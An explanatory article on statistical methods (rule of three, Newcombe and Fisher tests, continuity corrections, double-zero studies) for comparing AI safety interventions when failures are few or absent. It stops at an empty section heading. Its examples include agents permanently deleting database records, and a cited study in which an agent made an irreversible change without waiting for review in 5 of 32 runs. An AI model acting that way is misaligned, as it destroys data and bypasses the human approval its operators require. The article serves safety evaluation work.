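# Comparing two AI safety interventions when catastrophic failures are few or absent

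## What is being compared, and what does a count of zero say about one intervention?

A safety intervention is a change to an AI system, or to the software and people around it, meant to make harmful behaviour less likely. Examples include extra training, a filter on the model's output, and a rule that some actions need a human's approval. To compare two interventions, testers run the system many times under each and count the failures. A few hundred runs are often enough when failures are common. Catastrophic failures are harder to compare because a system close to release produces few of them under test, and often none, so testers end up comparing six failures with zero, or zero with zero. Surgeons and drug regulators faced this problem long before AI testers did, when judging treatments that had not yet killed anyone, and much of the relevant statistics was developed in medical journals.

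### Two agents, 1,000 runs each

Suppose a company has an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools as well as write text, and the agent can change records in a live database. The old version works unsupervised, while the new version must get approval before it deletes anything. The company's testers give each version 1,000 tasks in which a careless agent could permanently delete data, using a fresh copy of the database for every run. The old version permanently deletes data six times and the new version never does, or "6 to 0" for short.

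Each run is a *trial*, one independent opportunity for the failure to occur, and a trial that ends in the failure is an *event*. The trials under one version make up an *arm*, called the baseline arm for the old version and the treated arm for the new one. The company wants to know each arm's *true rate*, the probability that a trial ends in an event, but no one can observe it directly. The old version failed in 0.6% of its trials, but another 1,000 trials of the same agent could easily produce three events, or nine.

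The two usual ways to compare true rates are the *risk difference*, which is one arm's rate minus the other's, and the *risk ratio*, which is the treated arm's rate divided by the baseline arm's. A fall from 0.6% to 0.2% is a difference of 0.4 percentage points and a ratio of one third. A fall from 0.006% to 0.002% has the same ratio but prevents only a hundredth as many failures per run. People tend to use the ratio to judge whether a mechanism works, but they need the difference to count the harm avoided.

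In a red-team evaluation, people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the true failure rate depends on the model and also on how the testers try to provoke the failure, which tasks they draw and what the scoring rule counts as harm. The two arms of a comparison should therefore differ only in the intervention. Finding zero failures on test tasks also puts no limit on failures in real use unless the two kinds of task are similar, because the agent may fail only on a type of request that customers send every day but the test almost never includes.

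### The chance of a clean result

If one arm has a true event rate of p, a single trial passes without an event with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, these probabilities multiply, so n trials all pass without an event with probability (1 − p)^n. Most of what one can say about a count of zero follows from this formula.

For a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 trials, the formula gives 0.999^1000, or 37%. So an agent that destroys a database once in every 1,000 runs on average will complete a 1,000-run test without a failure more than a third of the time. Kaur tabulated the formula for several rates and test sizes, including 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The table shows some of those values and adds a column for 1,000 trials, calculated with the same formula.

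| True rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 1,000 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 36.8% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

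If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a test with 520 prompts, such as AdvBench, finds no failures 59% of the time. If the rate is 1 in 100, the test almost always finds at least one, so a count of zero on AdvBench is good evidence against a rate that high. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, a test of ordinary size almost always finds no failures, so a count of zero is little evidence that the danger is absent.

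Something similar happens with fairly frequent failures when there are very few trials, as there can be in agent tests because each run is slow and costly. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran AI agents repeatedly on the same office-software tasks, restoring the database before each run and checking afterwards which records had changed. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a review board before making an irreversible change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run has an 84% chance of showing no damage, four runs in a row are still slightly more likely than not to show none, and an auditor needs about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%. The auditor may need more than 18, because 5 in 32 is a rough measurement, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 33%. At the low end of that range, the auditor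 would need about 55 runs. Khurdi also designed the tasks so that damage would be frequent, which makes the 5 in 32 a poor guide to how often such agents do harm in ordinary work.

### The rule of three

The formula also works backwards. Given n trials and no event, one can ask how high the true rate could be before the clean result becomes hard to believe. The convention is to draw the line at 5%, that is, to look for the rate at which a clean result would occur only one time in twenty:

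(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand put forward in their 1983 medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients has suffered a complication, the upper 95% bound on its probability is about 3 in n. The bound is 1% for 300 trials without a failure, 0.57% (about one in 174) for 520, and 0.3% for 1,000. The new version of the database agent has a perfect record but could still be destroying data in three of every thousand runs.

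Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then reporting zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. The team collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, and computed the bound for each. The bounds ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. The smallest series had the highest bound because it included the fewest patients, so the higher bound is not evidence that its surgeons were worse.

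The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials. At 20 trials the error is still small (15% instead of the exact 14%), but at five trials, as Khurdi notes, it gives 60% instead of 45%, so one should solve the equation exactly. For other confidence levels, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the 3 with a general form, −ln(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error. For 99% confidence this is 4.6/n, or 0.46% after 1,000 trials without a failure.

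Statistical software often gives a higher upper limit than 3/n because of how it divides the error in a confidence interval. A *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that, over many repeated studies, captures the true value in a stated share of them, usually 95%. A two-sided 95% interval normally leaves 2.5% of the error below it and 2.5% above. With a count of zero, no error is possible below the interval because a rate cannot be negative, but the software may still allow only 2.5% above. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero*, a guide to a statistics program, explains that this "95%" interval really has 97.5% confidence. Its upper end is about 3.7/n, so two laboratories with the same 1,000 clean trials can correctly report upper limits of 0.30% and 0.37%.

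The textbook approximation for a confidence interval doesn't work when a test records no failures. The margin it puts around the observed rate is calculated from that rate, so when the rate is zero, the margin is zero too. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the failure impossible. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper in emergency medicine, warned that the common approximate methods do not apply when no adverse event has occurred, and added that authors often left the interval out of their reports.

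Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes how often intervals from valid studies contain the true value in the long run, not the probability that any single interval does. So 1,000 trials without a failure do not establish a 95% probability that the agent's true failure rate is under 0.3%. This mistake is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies on how people read statistics, found that a high proportion of respondents overstated how certain it was that an interval contained the true value.

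To get a probability for the rate itself, one needs a prior, a distribution that expresses what one believed about the rate before the test. With zero events, the result depends heavily on the prior. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, 1,000 clean trials give an upper 95% limit of 0.3%, the same as the rule of three. Jeffreys's prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, gives about 0.19%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, use conflicts of this kind to argue for priors that contain real information. They add that a 95% bound adopted out of caution can backfire when it is used in a later calculation. I think this second point is more important in practice. For example, multiplying 0.3% by a million runs gives 3,000 destroyed databases, a worst case that can be mistaken for a forecast. As long as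 readers treat it as a ceiling, the rule-of-three bound is still better to publish, because it needs no agreement about priors.

### Below a limit, or safer than the alternative?

A count of zero can show that one system's rate lies below a limit. Suppose the company will release the new version only if its true rate is under 0.5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat such claims as one-sided hypothesis tests, which assume that the rate equals the limit and measure how surprising the data would be. The measure is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the actual one, if the assumed rate and all the other assumptions are correct. For zero events in 1,000 trials, the p-value is 0.995^1000, or 0.7%, so the company can reasonably reject a rate of 0.5% or more. If the limit were 0.1%, the same result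 would have a p-value of 37%, and the company could not reject a rate at or above the limit. The rule of three is the same test solved for the limit at which the p-value is 5%, which is 0.3% here.

A test can also fail a system that deserves to pass. *Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Showing that a failure rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent with a true rate of 0.01%, ten times better than required, has only a 74% chance of completing them without one, so the test's power is 74%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied such calculations to published evaluations and found that several widely cited claims of absence were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

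Showing that one system is safer than another is harder than showing that a system's failure rate is below a limit, and people often support the first claim with evidence that bears only on the second. The company knows its limit exactly because it chose it, but it must estimate the old version's true rate as well as the new version's. Using two-sided ranges for both, the old version's six events in 1,000 trials are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.3%, and the new version's record of no events is compatible with any rate up to 0.37%. Combining those two ranges into one range for the difference requires a separate method.

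Comparing upper limits on two failure rates is no substitute for comparing the rates themselves. If one agent has 300 clean trials and another has 3,000, the rule of three gives upper limits of 1% and 0.1%, but the tenfold gap comes entirely from the number of trials. Quigley, Revie and Dawson make a related complaint in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. The rule gives a worst case for the arm without events but no equally simple figure for the arm with some, so decision-makers end up comparing a pessimistic estimate with an average one. In their example, a hospital inserted 2 of 500 feeding tubes wrongly, a rate of 0.4%. After it required a radiologist to check each X-ray, 125 tubes went in without a known complication. By the rule of three, the new risk could be as high as 2.4%, six times the old rate, which makes the extra check appear to increase the risk.

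They instead estimate the rate as 2/(5n) when there are no events and as the observed proportion otherwise. That gives 0.32% for the new procedure, and they conclude that it reduced the risk. I don't think the data support this. If the true rate were still 0.4%, there would be a 61% chance of placing 125 tubes in a row without an event. The formula also gives a rate below 0.4% for any series of more than 100 tubes without an event, even if no radiologist had looked at the X-rays. A single best guess is useful for ranking options, but it doesn't show how weak the evidence for that ranking is.

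The last difficulty is that the difference between two low failure rates is small. An intervention that halves a true rate of 1 in 1,000 raises the chance of seeing no failures in a 520-prompt test from 59% to 77%, so a test with no failures is likely with or without the intervention. Kaur compares ruling out a failure rate with detecting a reduction in it, using a higher rate at which testing is easier. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level takes 299 prompts with no failures, while an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts in each arm. This comparison makes ruling out a rate look somewhat easier than it is, because a system with a true rate of 0.5% would get through 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time.

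## How uncertain is the difference between two small counts?

With 1,000 trials in each arm, a result of 6 to 0 means that the old version of the database agent failed 0.6 percentage points more often than the new one, and 4 to 0 means 0.4 points more often. The true difference could be larger or smaller, and could even favour the old version. Statisticians have several methods for estimating how far the true difference might be from the observed one. With so few events, the choice of method can change the conclusion, because some methods detect a difference at 4 to 0 and others only at 5 to 0 or 6 to 0. In the intervals below, a positive difference means that the baseline arm fails more often.

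### Why the two most common methods fail

The textbook interval, which shrinks to zero width for a single arm without events, is called the Wald interval. For a difference, it starts from the observed rates in the two arms, p̂₁ and p̂₂, and puts a margin around their difference:

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) ± 1.96 × √( p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂ )

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference. Each arm contributes one term to it. When the counts are 4 and 0, the treated arm's term is zero, as if its rate were known to be exactly zero. The interval runs from 0.01 to 0.79 percentage points, which excludes zero, so a team relying on it would announce that the new version is safer. If neither arm has an event, both terms are zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

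Statisticians judge an interval method by its *coverage*, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. Suppose the old version fails on average once in 1,000 runs and the new version never fails, so the true difference is 0.1 percentage points. If each version is run 1,000 times, about 37% of comparisons will show no failures from either version. The Wald interval in those comparisons contains only zero, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true difference at most 63% of the time.

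Evaluators of AI agents run into the same problem with ordinary success rates, because an agent often passes every run of a task or fails every run. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated computer-use agents with three runs per configuration, which is typical in that field. The Wald interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time.

The ordinary bootstrap does no better. It draws a new sample of trials at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling an arm with no recorded events can never produce one, so the bootstrap also treats that arm's rate as exactly zero. With 4 events in one arm and 0 in the other, the interval is about 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, which again excludes zero. With no events in either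 arm, every resample gives a difference of zero. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the bootstrap's 95% intervals for pass/fail data contained the true value 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% of the time with 100.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wald interval and the basic bootstrap, which it describes as the most commonly used methods in practice, performed worst. A bootstrap that adds a small artificial count to the data before resampling had proper coverage in the same tests.

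### Intervals that allow for events nobody saw

Better methods don't use the observed rate of zero to calculate the margin. The simplest of them, for a single arm, is the Wilson interval. It tries every possible true rate p, works out the standard error that p itself would produce, √(p(1 − p)/n), and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With no events, the condition is p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

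p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84),

which is 0.38% for 1,000 trials, very close to the exact two-sided limit of 0.37%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of passes that agents had not earned, uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero.

Newcombe's method, from 1998, combines two Wilson intervals into one interval for the difference. For 4 to 0 it works like this:

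1. The Wilson interval for 4 events in 1,000 trials is 0.16% to 1.02%. The observed rate of 0.40% lies 0.24 points above the lower end and 0.62 points below the upper end.
2. The Wilson interval for no events in 1,000 trials is 0% to 0.38%, so the observed rate lies at the lower end and 0.38 points below the upper one.
3. The difference is smallest when the baseline rate is low and the treated rate is high. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the lower margin is √(0.24² + 0.38²) = 0.45 points, and the lower end of the interval is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05.
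4. The difference is largest when the baseline rate is high and the treated rate is low. The upper margin is √(0.62² + 0²) = 0.62 points, and the upper end is 0.40 + 0.62 = 1.02.

If the old version fails four times and the new version doesn't fail at all, the new version might prevent up to ten failures per 1,000 runs or cause up to one extra failure per 2,000. If the counts are six and zero, the interval for the reduction in failure rate is 0.10 to 1.30 percentage points, which excludes zero.

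Newcombe's interval is usually slightly too wide when both rates are low. Mohammed (2026), in *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval*, calculated exact coverage for 45 trials per arm. With a true rate of 10% in both arms, coverage was 96.6% for Newcombe's interval and 94.1% for the Wald interval. The excess grows as events become rarer. With a true rate of 0.2% and 1,000 trials in each arm, Newcombe's coverage is about 98%. Newcombe's interval can also be too narrow, but mainly when one rate is very high and the other very low, which matters little for catastrophic failures. Mohammed also proposes a new interval that assumes the largest standard error compatible with each possible difference. This guarantees at least the nominal coverage, up to the error of the normal approximation, but makes the interval a poor choice for rare failures. Its coverage is already 99.9% when the true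 rate is 10% in both arms, and running more trials doesn't remove the excess.

Miettinen and Nurminen's method applies Wilson's idea directly to the difference. For each possible true difference, it finds the best-fitting pair of rates that differ by exactly that amount and uses them to calculate a standard error. The interval contains every possible difference that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed difference. With counts of 4 and 0, for example, the best-fitting common rate for a difference of zero is 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%, which gives a standard error of 0.20 points. The observed difference of 0.40 points is 2.00 standard errors from zero, so zero is just outside the interval, which runs from 0.02 to 1.02 points.

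Miettinen and Nurminen's method has a reputation for giving conservative intervals. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* compared five methods on antibiotic trials and found that this one gave the most conservative interval in 65% of cases, though it rarely changed a trial's conclusion. The reputation doesn't hold for very rare events. At 4 events to 0, the method's interval excludes zero, while Newcombe's includes it. The method also assumes that the difference follows a bell curve, which is a rough approximation with four events.

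Agresti and Caffo's method is the easiest to do by hand. It adds two successes and two failures, as described in the title of their 2000 paper, which is listed in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025). Each arm gets one of each, so 4 to 0 becomes 5 in 1,002 against 1 in 1,002, and the Wald formula then gives an interval of −0.08 to 0.88 points. The added events keep the interval from collapsing, but it is still symmetric, while the uncertainty after four events is not. Its upper end is therefore lower than the other two corrected methods give.

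| Interval for the difference, in percentage points | 4 to 0 | 5 to 0 | 6 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.01 to 0.79 | 0.06 to 0.94 | 0.12 to 1.08 |
| Agresti–Caffo | −0.08 to 0.88 | −0.02 to 1.02 | 0.05 to 1.15 |
| Newcombe | −0.05 to 1.02 | 0.02 to 1.17 | 0.10 to 1.30 |
| Miettinen–Nurminen | 0.02 to 1.02 | 0.12 to 1.17 | 0.22 to 1.30 |

All four methods give intervals that exclude zero when the counts are 6 and 0. When the counts are 4 and 0 or 5 and 0, only some of the intervals exclude zero, so a team that chooses its method after seeing the counts can choose which result to report.

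### Fisher's exact test and the six-to-zero rule

Fisher's exact test needs no bell curve. It takes the total number of events as given and asks how they would have fallen between the arms if the intervention made no difference. With arms of equal size, each event is as likely to land in one arm as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance that all four of four events land in the baseline arm is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. A two-sided test also counts the equally lopsided result in the other direction, 0 to 4, which doubles the chance to 1 in 8. In general, a result of k to 0 has a two-sided p-value of about

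p ≈ 2 × (1/2)^k.

This gives 0.125 for 4 to 0, about 0.062 for 5 to 0 and about 0.031 for 6 to 0. When one group has no events, the other therefore needs at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. With five or fewer events in total, Fisher's test cannot give a significant result, even if the intervention works perfectly.

The number of trials hardly affects the p-value, because the formula contains only the number of events. A 6 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.031 with either 1,000 or a million trials per arm. The number of trials makes a noticeable difference only in small arms, where each event leaves one fewer trial in which another could occur, so the next event is slightly more likely to fall in the other arm. With 20 trials per arm, a 5 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.047 and is just significant.

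If the treated arm has one event, the baseline arm needs eight for a significant difference. It needs ten if the treated arm has two, and twelve if it has three. A single failure by the new version changes a 6 to 0 split to 6 to 1 and raises the p-value from 0.031 to 0.125. These figures assume arms of equal size. If the treated arm has three times as many trials, each event has only a 1 in 4 chance of being in the baseline arm when the rates are equal, so the chance that four events are all there is 1 in 256. Fisher's test also assumes that the two arms are separate samples, so a team that runs the same tasks under both versions may need a paired test.

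Fisher's test is conservative when failures are rare. If both versions fail in 0.2% of runs and each gets 1,000 runs, the test gives a false positive in only about 0.5% of comparisons, a tenth of what the 0.05 threshold allows. Most such comparisons produce fewer than six failures in total, which is too few for any split between the versions to be significant.

Unconditional tests, which George Barnard proposed in the 1940s, are meant to recover some of this lost sensitivity. They don't treat the total number of events as fixed. The analyst ranks every possible pair of counts by how strongly it suggests a difference, then calculates the chance of a result ranked at least as high as the observed one if both arms have the same underlying rate. That chance depends on the shared rate, which is unknown, so the p-value is the highest chance across all possible rates.

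Fay and Hunsberger (2019) reviewed these tests in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* and found that the best of them are more powerful than Fisher's. How much more depends on how the test ranks results. Ranking them by the difference divided by its standard error gives 4 to 0 a p-value just under 0.05. Boschloo's test ranks them by Fisher's own p-value, so it is never less powerful than Fisher's test, but with 1,000 trials per arm it lowers the p-value for a 5 to 0 result only to about 0.06. This is because the search for the highest chance includes shared failure rates near 50%, which are implausible for this agent. Berger and Boos's adjustment, which Fay and Hunsberger also describe, limits the search to rates that are plausible given the data and adds a tiny amount to the p-value.

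The *mid-p* method is a simpler compromise. It adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of anything more extreme. When all the failures occur under one intervention, this halves Fisher's p-value, so a 5 to 0 split becomes significant, with a p-value of 0.031. The method doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate below 5%, but Fay and Hunsberger cite calculations for 3,125 situations with equal true rates, and the rate stayed within that limit in about 90 to 95% of them.

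Whether 4 to 0 should count as evidence of a difference depends partly on what the p-value is for. If a company runs hundreds of comparisons and acts only on significant ones, an unconditional test keeps its false alarm rate below 5% and misses fewer real differences than Fisher's test. The statistician Frank Yates defended Fisher's approach, arguing that researchers should report p-values rather than accept-or-reject verdicts, and that the total number of events carries almost no information about which version is safer. For someone looking at one finished comparison, Yates's argument is stronger. If the versions were equally safe, four failures would all fall on one side one time in eight. An unconditional test keeps its overall error rate below 5% partly because many comparisons of equally safe versions would produce too few failures to reject anything, but that doesn't help interpret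 a comparison that has already produced four.

Many reports give a p-value from one method and an interval from another, and the two can disagree. At 5 to 0, Newcombe's interval excludes zero although Fisher's p-value is 0.062. Fay and Hunsberger warn that the default settings of the statistics programs R and SAS can produce a similar disagreement for the odds ratio, a measure related to the risk ratio. They suggest pairing Fisher's test with a *melded* interval, which combines exact intervals for the two arms and excludes zero exactly when the one-sided Fisher test is significant at 2.5%. The melded interval for the difference is −0.09 to 1.02 percentage points at 4 to 0, and 0.05 to 1.30 at 6 to 0.

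### How large could the risk ratio be?

The coin-toss argument also gives an interval for the risk ratio. Suppose the new version's true rate is R times the old version's. With equal arms and rare events, each event then has a chance of 1/(1 + R) of landing in the baseline arm, and the chance that all k events land there is (1/(1 + R))^k. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the R at which this chance falls to 2.5%, or 1 in 40. Solving for R gives

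R = 40^(1/k) − 1.

The lower end of the interval is zero, because a perfect intervention would also produce no failures. If the old version fails 4 times and the new one never fails, the risk ratio could be anywhere from 0 to about 1.5, so the new version may fail up to about 50% more often than the old one. At 5 to 0, the upper end is 1.09. At 6 to 0, it is 0.85, so the data favour the new version but are still compatible with a reduction of only 15%.

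This is the exact conditional interval. It is "conditional" because it takes the total number of events as given. The calculation gives the odds ratio, but Fay and Hunsberger note that the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly the same when both rates are small. The interval's coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95%. Because event counts are whole numbers, the true coverage is usually higher and the interval wider than necessary. The mid-p version lowers the upper end from 1.5 to 1.1 when the counts are 4 and 0, and from 0.85 to 0.65 when they are 6 and 0. If neither arm has any events, the data provide no information about the ratio.

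A long test and a short one can give the same interval for the risk ratio but very different intervals for the difference in risk. If 6 failures in one arm and 0 in the other came from 100,000 trials per arm instead of 1,000, the interval for the risk ratio would still be 0 to 0.85, but Newcombe's interval for the difference would shrink from 0.10–1.30 percentage points to about 0.001–0.013. The evidence that the approval rule works is equally strong in both cases.

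### Adding half an event

The usual large-sample formula for the risk ratio fails when an arm has no events. It uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is undefined if either arm's count is zero, and its standard error requires dividing by each arm's event count. The common fix is a *continuity correction*, which adds 0.5 to both the events and the non-events in each arm. Software then reports a finite ratio and an ordinary-looking interval, but the added half event largely determines both.

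With 6 to 0, the correction changes the counts to 6.5 and 0.5, which gives a risk ratio of 0.5/6.5, or 0.077. The squared standard error of its logarithm is approximately

1/0.5 + 1/6.5 = 2 + 0.15 = 2.15.

The half event added to the treated arm contributes 2 of the 2.15 in the variance of the log ratio, or 93%. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 1.36, so it includes a ratio of 1, meaning no benefit, whereas the exact interval stops at 0.85. The corrected interval excludes 1 only once the counts reach 9 to 0, while the exact interval does so at 6 to 0.

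The choice of 0.5 is a convention, and the estimate depends on it. Adding 1 instead gives a ratio of 1/7, or 0.14, for the same counts of 6 and 0, almost double the first estimate. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared several corrections in *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*. In their simulations with low event rates, the 0.5 correction gave the widest intervals, while the 1 correction gave the shortest intervals but sometimes had poor coverage.

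Adding 0.5 to each failure count distorts the comparison more when the arms differ in size. If the old version has 1,000 trials, the new one has 3,000 and neither fails, the correction gives a failure-rate ratio of one third, an apparent two-thirds reduction. Wei and colleagues describe an alternative that adds an amount proportional to each arm's size, which brings the ratio back to 1.

Corrections of this kind are routine in medicine. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis*, added 0.5 to every cell when a trial of these two skin drugs had no events. Their pooled risk ratio for conjunctivitis with dupilumab was 2.01, with an interval from 0.29 to 13.77, and they warned that the corrections for some of the rarer side effects might introduce bias. A meta-analysis, which combines many trials, sometimes needs such a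 correction to fit a standard model. A comparison of two arms doesn't, because the exact interval for the ratio works without it.

### Six failures to one in PresenceBench

These methods can be applied to real counts from *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models give better help when told about the user's current state, such as how focused or tired the person is. In one arm the model received no description of the user's state, and in another it received the description with instructions on how to adapt its answer. Human raters checked whether each response fell below a minimum standard of safety, for example by telling someone with sudden stroke-like symptoms to wait until tomorrow.

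The raters found unsafe answers in 6 of 72 cases (8.3%) with the description and instructions and in 1 of 72 (1.4%) without them, although the intervention was meant to improve the answers. The difference, treated arm minus baseline arm, is 6.9 points. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues report a Newcombe interval from −0.6 to 15.7 points and a Fisher p-value of 0.116. The coin-toss approximation gives nearly the same result, since the chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 in seven tosses is 16 in 128, or 0.125. The two values differ slightly because of the size of the arms. Adjusting for the study's other safety comparisons raises the Fisher p-value to 0.579.

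Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call the imbalance "hypothesis-generating" and don't claim that the instructions made the models either less safe or safer. The interval supports that caution, since it runs from preventing about one unsafe answer in every 170 cases to causing almost one in every six. The exact conditional method gives a range of about 0.7 to 280 for the risk ratio. A p-value of 0.116 therefore doesn't show that the instructions are harmless. If the six failures came from only a few of the benchmark's scenarios, the evidence of harm would be weaker still, because Fisher's test assumes that failures are independent.

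## If neither intervention shows a failure, what has been learned?

Suppose the company gives both versions of its database agent a new set of 1,000 tasks, and neither version deletes anything. Statisticians call this a *double zero*. The result limits the difference between the two failure rates in percentage points, but it gives no information about their ratio. The new version could still be a hundred times safer or a hundred times more dangerous than the old one.

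### A limit on the difference but not on the ratio

Each arm's Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.38%, so Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval for the difference of −0.38 to 0.38 percentage points. The approval rule could be either preventing or causing almost four deletions in every 1,000 runs. With 10,000 runs without a deletion in each arm, the interval would shrink to about ±0.04 points.

For the ratio, let p be the old version's true rate and R × p the new version's. The chance that both versions complete n trials without an event is

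(1 − p)^n × (1 − Rp)^n.

For any R, the chance that both arms stay clean approaches 100% as p shrinks. If the old version deletes data once in a million runs and the new one once in 100 million, two arms of 1,000 trials will both be clean 99.9% of the time. The figure is the same if the rates are swapped. If both arms stay clean, running more trials lowers the failure rates that fit the data, but every ratio between them is still possible.

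Outside information about one arm can change how we interpret zero failures in both, sometimes by weakening the evidence for an intervention. Suppose the old version deleted data in 0.5% of the tasks in customers' logs. It would have only a 0.7% chance of completing 1,000 similar tasks without a deletion. If neither version deleted data in a test of that size, this would suggest that the test tasks were easier than the customers' tasks, and the absence of deletions by the new version would be poor evidence that the approval rule works.

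### Whether to pool or drop clean studies

Medical researchers encounter double zeros, studies with no events in either arm, when they combine many small studies of a rare side effect. *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization* (2026) simulated meta-analyses modelled on real medical reviews, and between 6% and 36% of the studies were double zeros, depending on the scenario. Researchers normally include these studies when they pool risk differences but leave them out when they pool risk ratios or odds ratios, because neither ratio can be calculated from two zeros.

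Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene (2007), in *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, argue that meta-analyses should always include trials with no events in either arm (double zeros). They reason that such a trial shows that both arms have low and fairly similar rates, so dropping it may exaggerate the treatment's effect. They reanalysed three published meta-analyses with and without the double zeros, using the usual correction of half an event. In a meta-analysis of low-dose dopamine for kidney problems, more than 70% of the trials were double zeros, and including them narrowed the confidence interval without moving the estimate. In one on antibiotics for sore throat, including them reduced the apparent protection against rheumatic fever, but it stayed significant. In the third, on heparin after hip-fracture surgery, all eight non-fatal lung clots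 occurred in the same arm, and the pooled risk difference was no longer significant once the double zeros were included. Including double zeros generally changed the pooled ratios much less than the pooled risk differences.

The case for dropping double zeros rests on the coin-toss argument behind Fisher's test. A study with no events contains no tosses, so it can't show whether the coin is biased. *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a derivation by Böhning and Sangnawakij that reaches this conclusion for two common models. The argument also exposes a weakness in the reanalysis by Friedrich and colleagues, where double zeros could affect the pooled ratio only through the half an event added to each arm. That addition produces a ratio near 1 whatever the true ratio is.

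Some models can use double zeros without adding artificial events. A beta-binomial model, for example, assumes that failure rates in different studies come from a shared distribution, so even a study without events helps to estimate that distribution. *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies* (2023) uses a different method to include double zeros. In one set of its simulations, with true odds ratios from 2 to 9, keeping them brought little visible gain in estimating the ratio. The new method's 95% intervals had 96–98% coverage, while the older Mantel–Haenszel method, which gives double zeros no weight, had 93–96% coverage with narrower intervals.

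Most reviewers leave out double-zero studies, which recorded no events in either arm. Xu and colleagues examined reviews of medical side effects published between 2015 and 2020 and found 169 that contained such studies. Of these, 125 left them out, and 108 of the 125 didn't discuss how this might have affected their results. An early meta-analysis of physical distancing against COVID-19 had seven studies, six of them with a zero in at least one arm, and its analysts left out the two double-zero studies. *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) reran the analysis with those two included and warned that leaving such studies out can alter the results. Xu and colleagues recommend analysing the data with and without double-zero studies. They also point out that a published zero may only mean that the investigators didn't report the harm.

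Much of the dispute over whether to keep test suites with no failures goes away once it is clear which quantity matters. Suppose the company runs five suites, each with 1,000 trials per arm. One suite has 6 failures in the comparison arm and none in the approval-rule arm, and the other four have no failures in either arm. The exact interval for the risk ratio is 0 to 0.85 with or without the four clean suites. But the risk difference is 0.6 percentage points in the first suite and only 0.12 across all five, with a Newcombe interval of about 0.02 to 0.26. A company that wants to know whether the approval rule works loses nothing by dropping the clean suites. If it wants to know how many failures the rule prevents in everyday use, it has to keep them and weight each suite by how often customers send tasks of that kind. Adding up the counts is safe here because the arms are the same size in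 every suite. With unequal arms, as Xu and colleagues warn, a trend present in every study can disappear or reverse in the total.

### Showing that two rates are close enough

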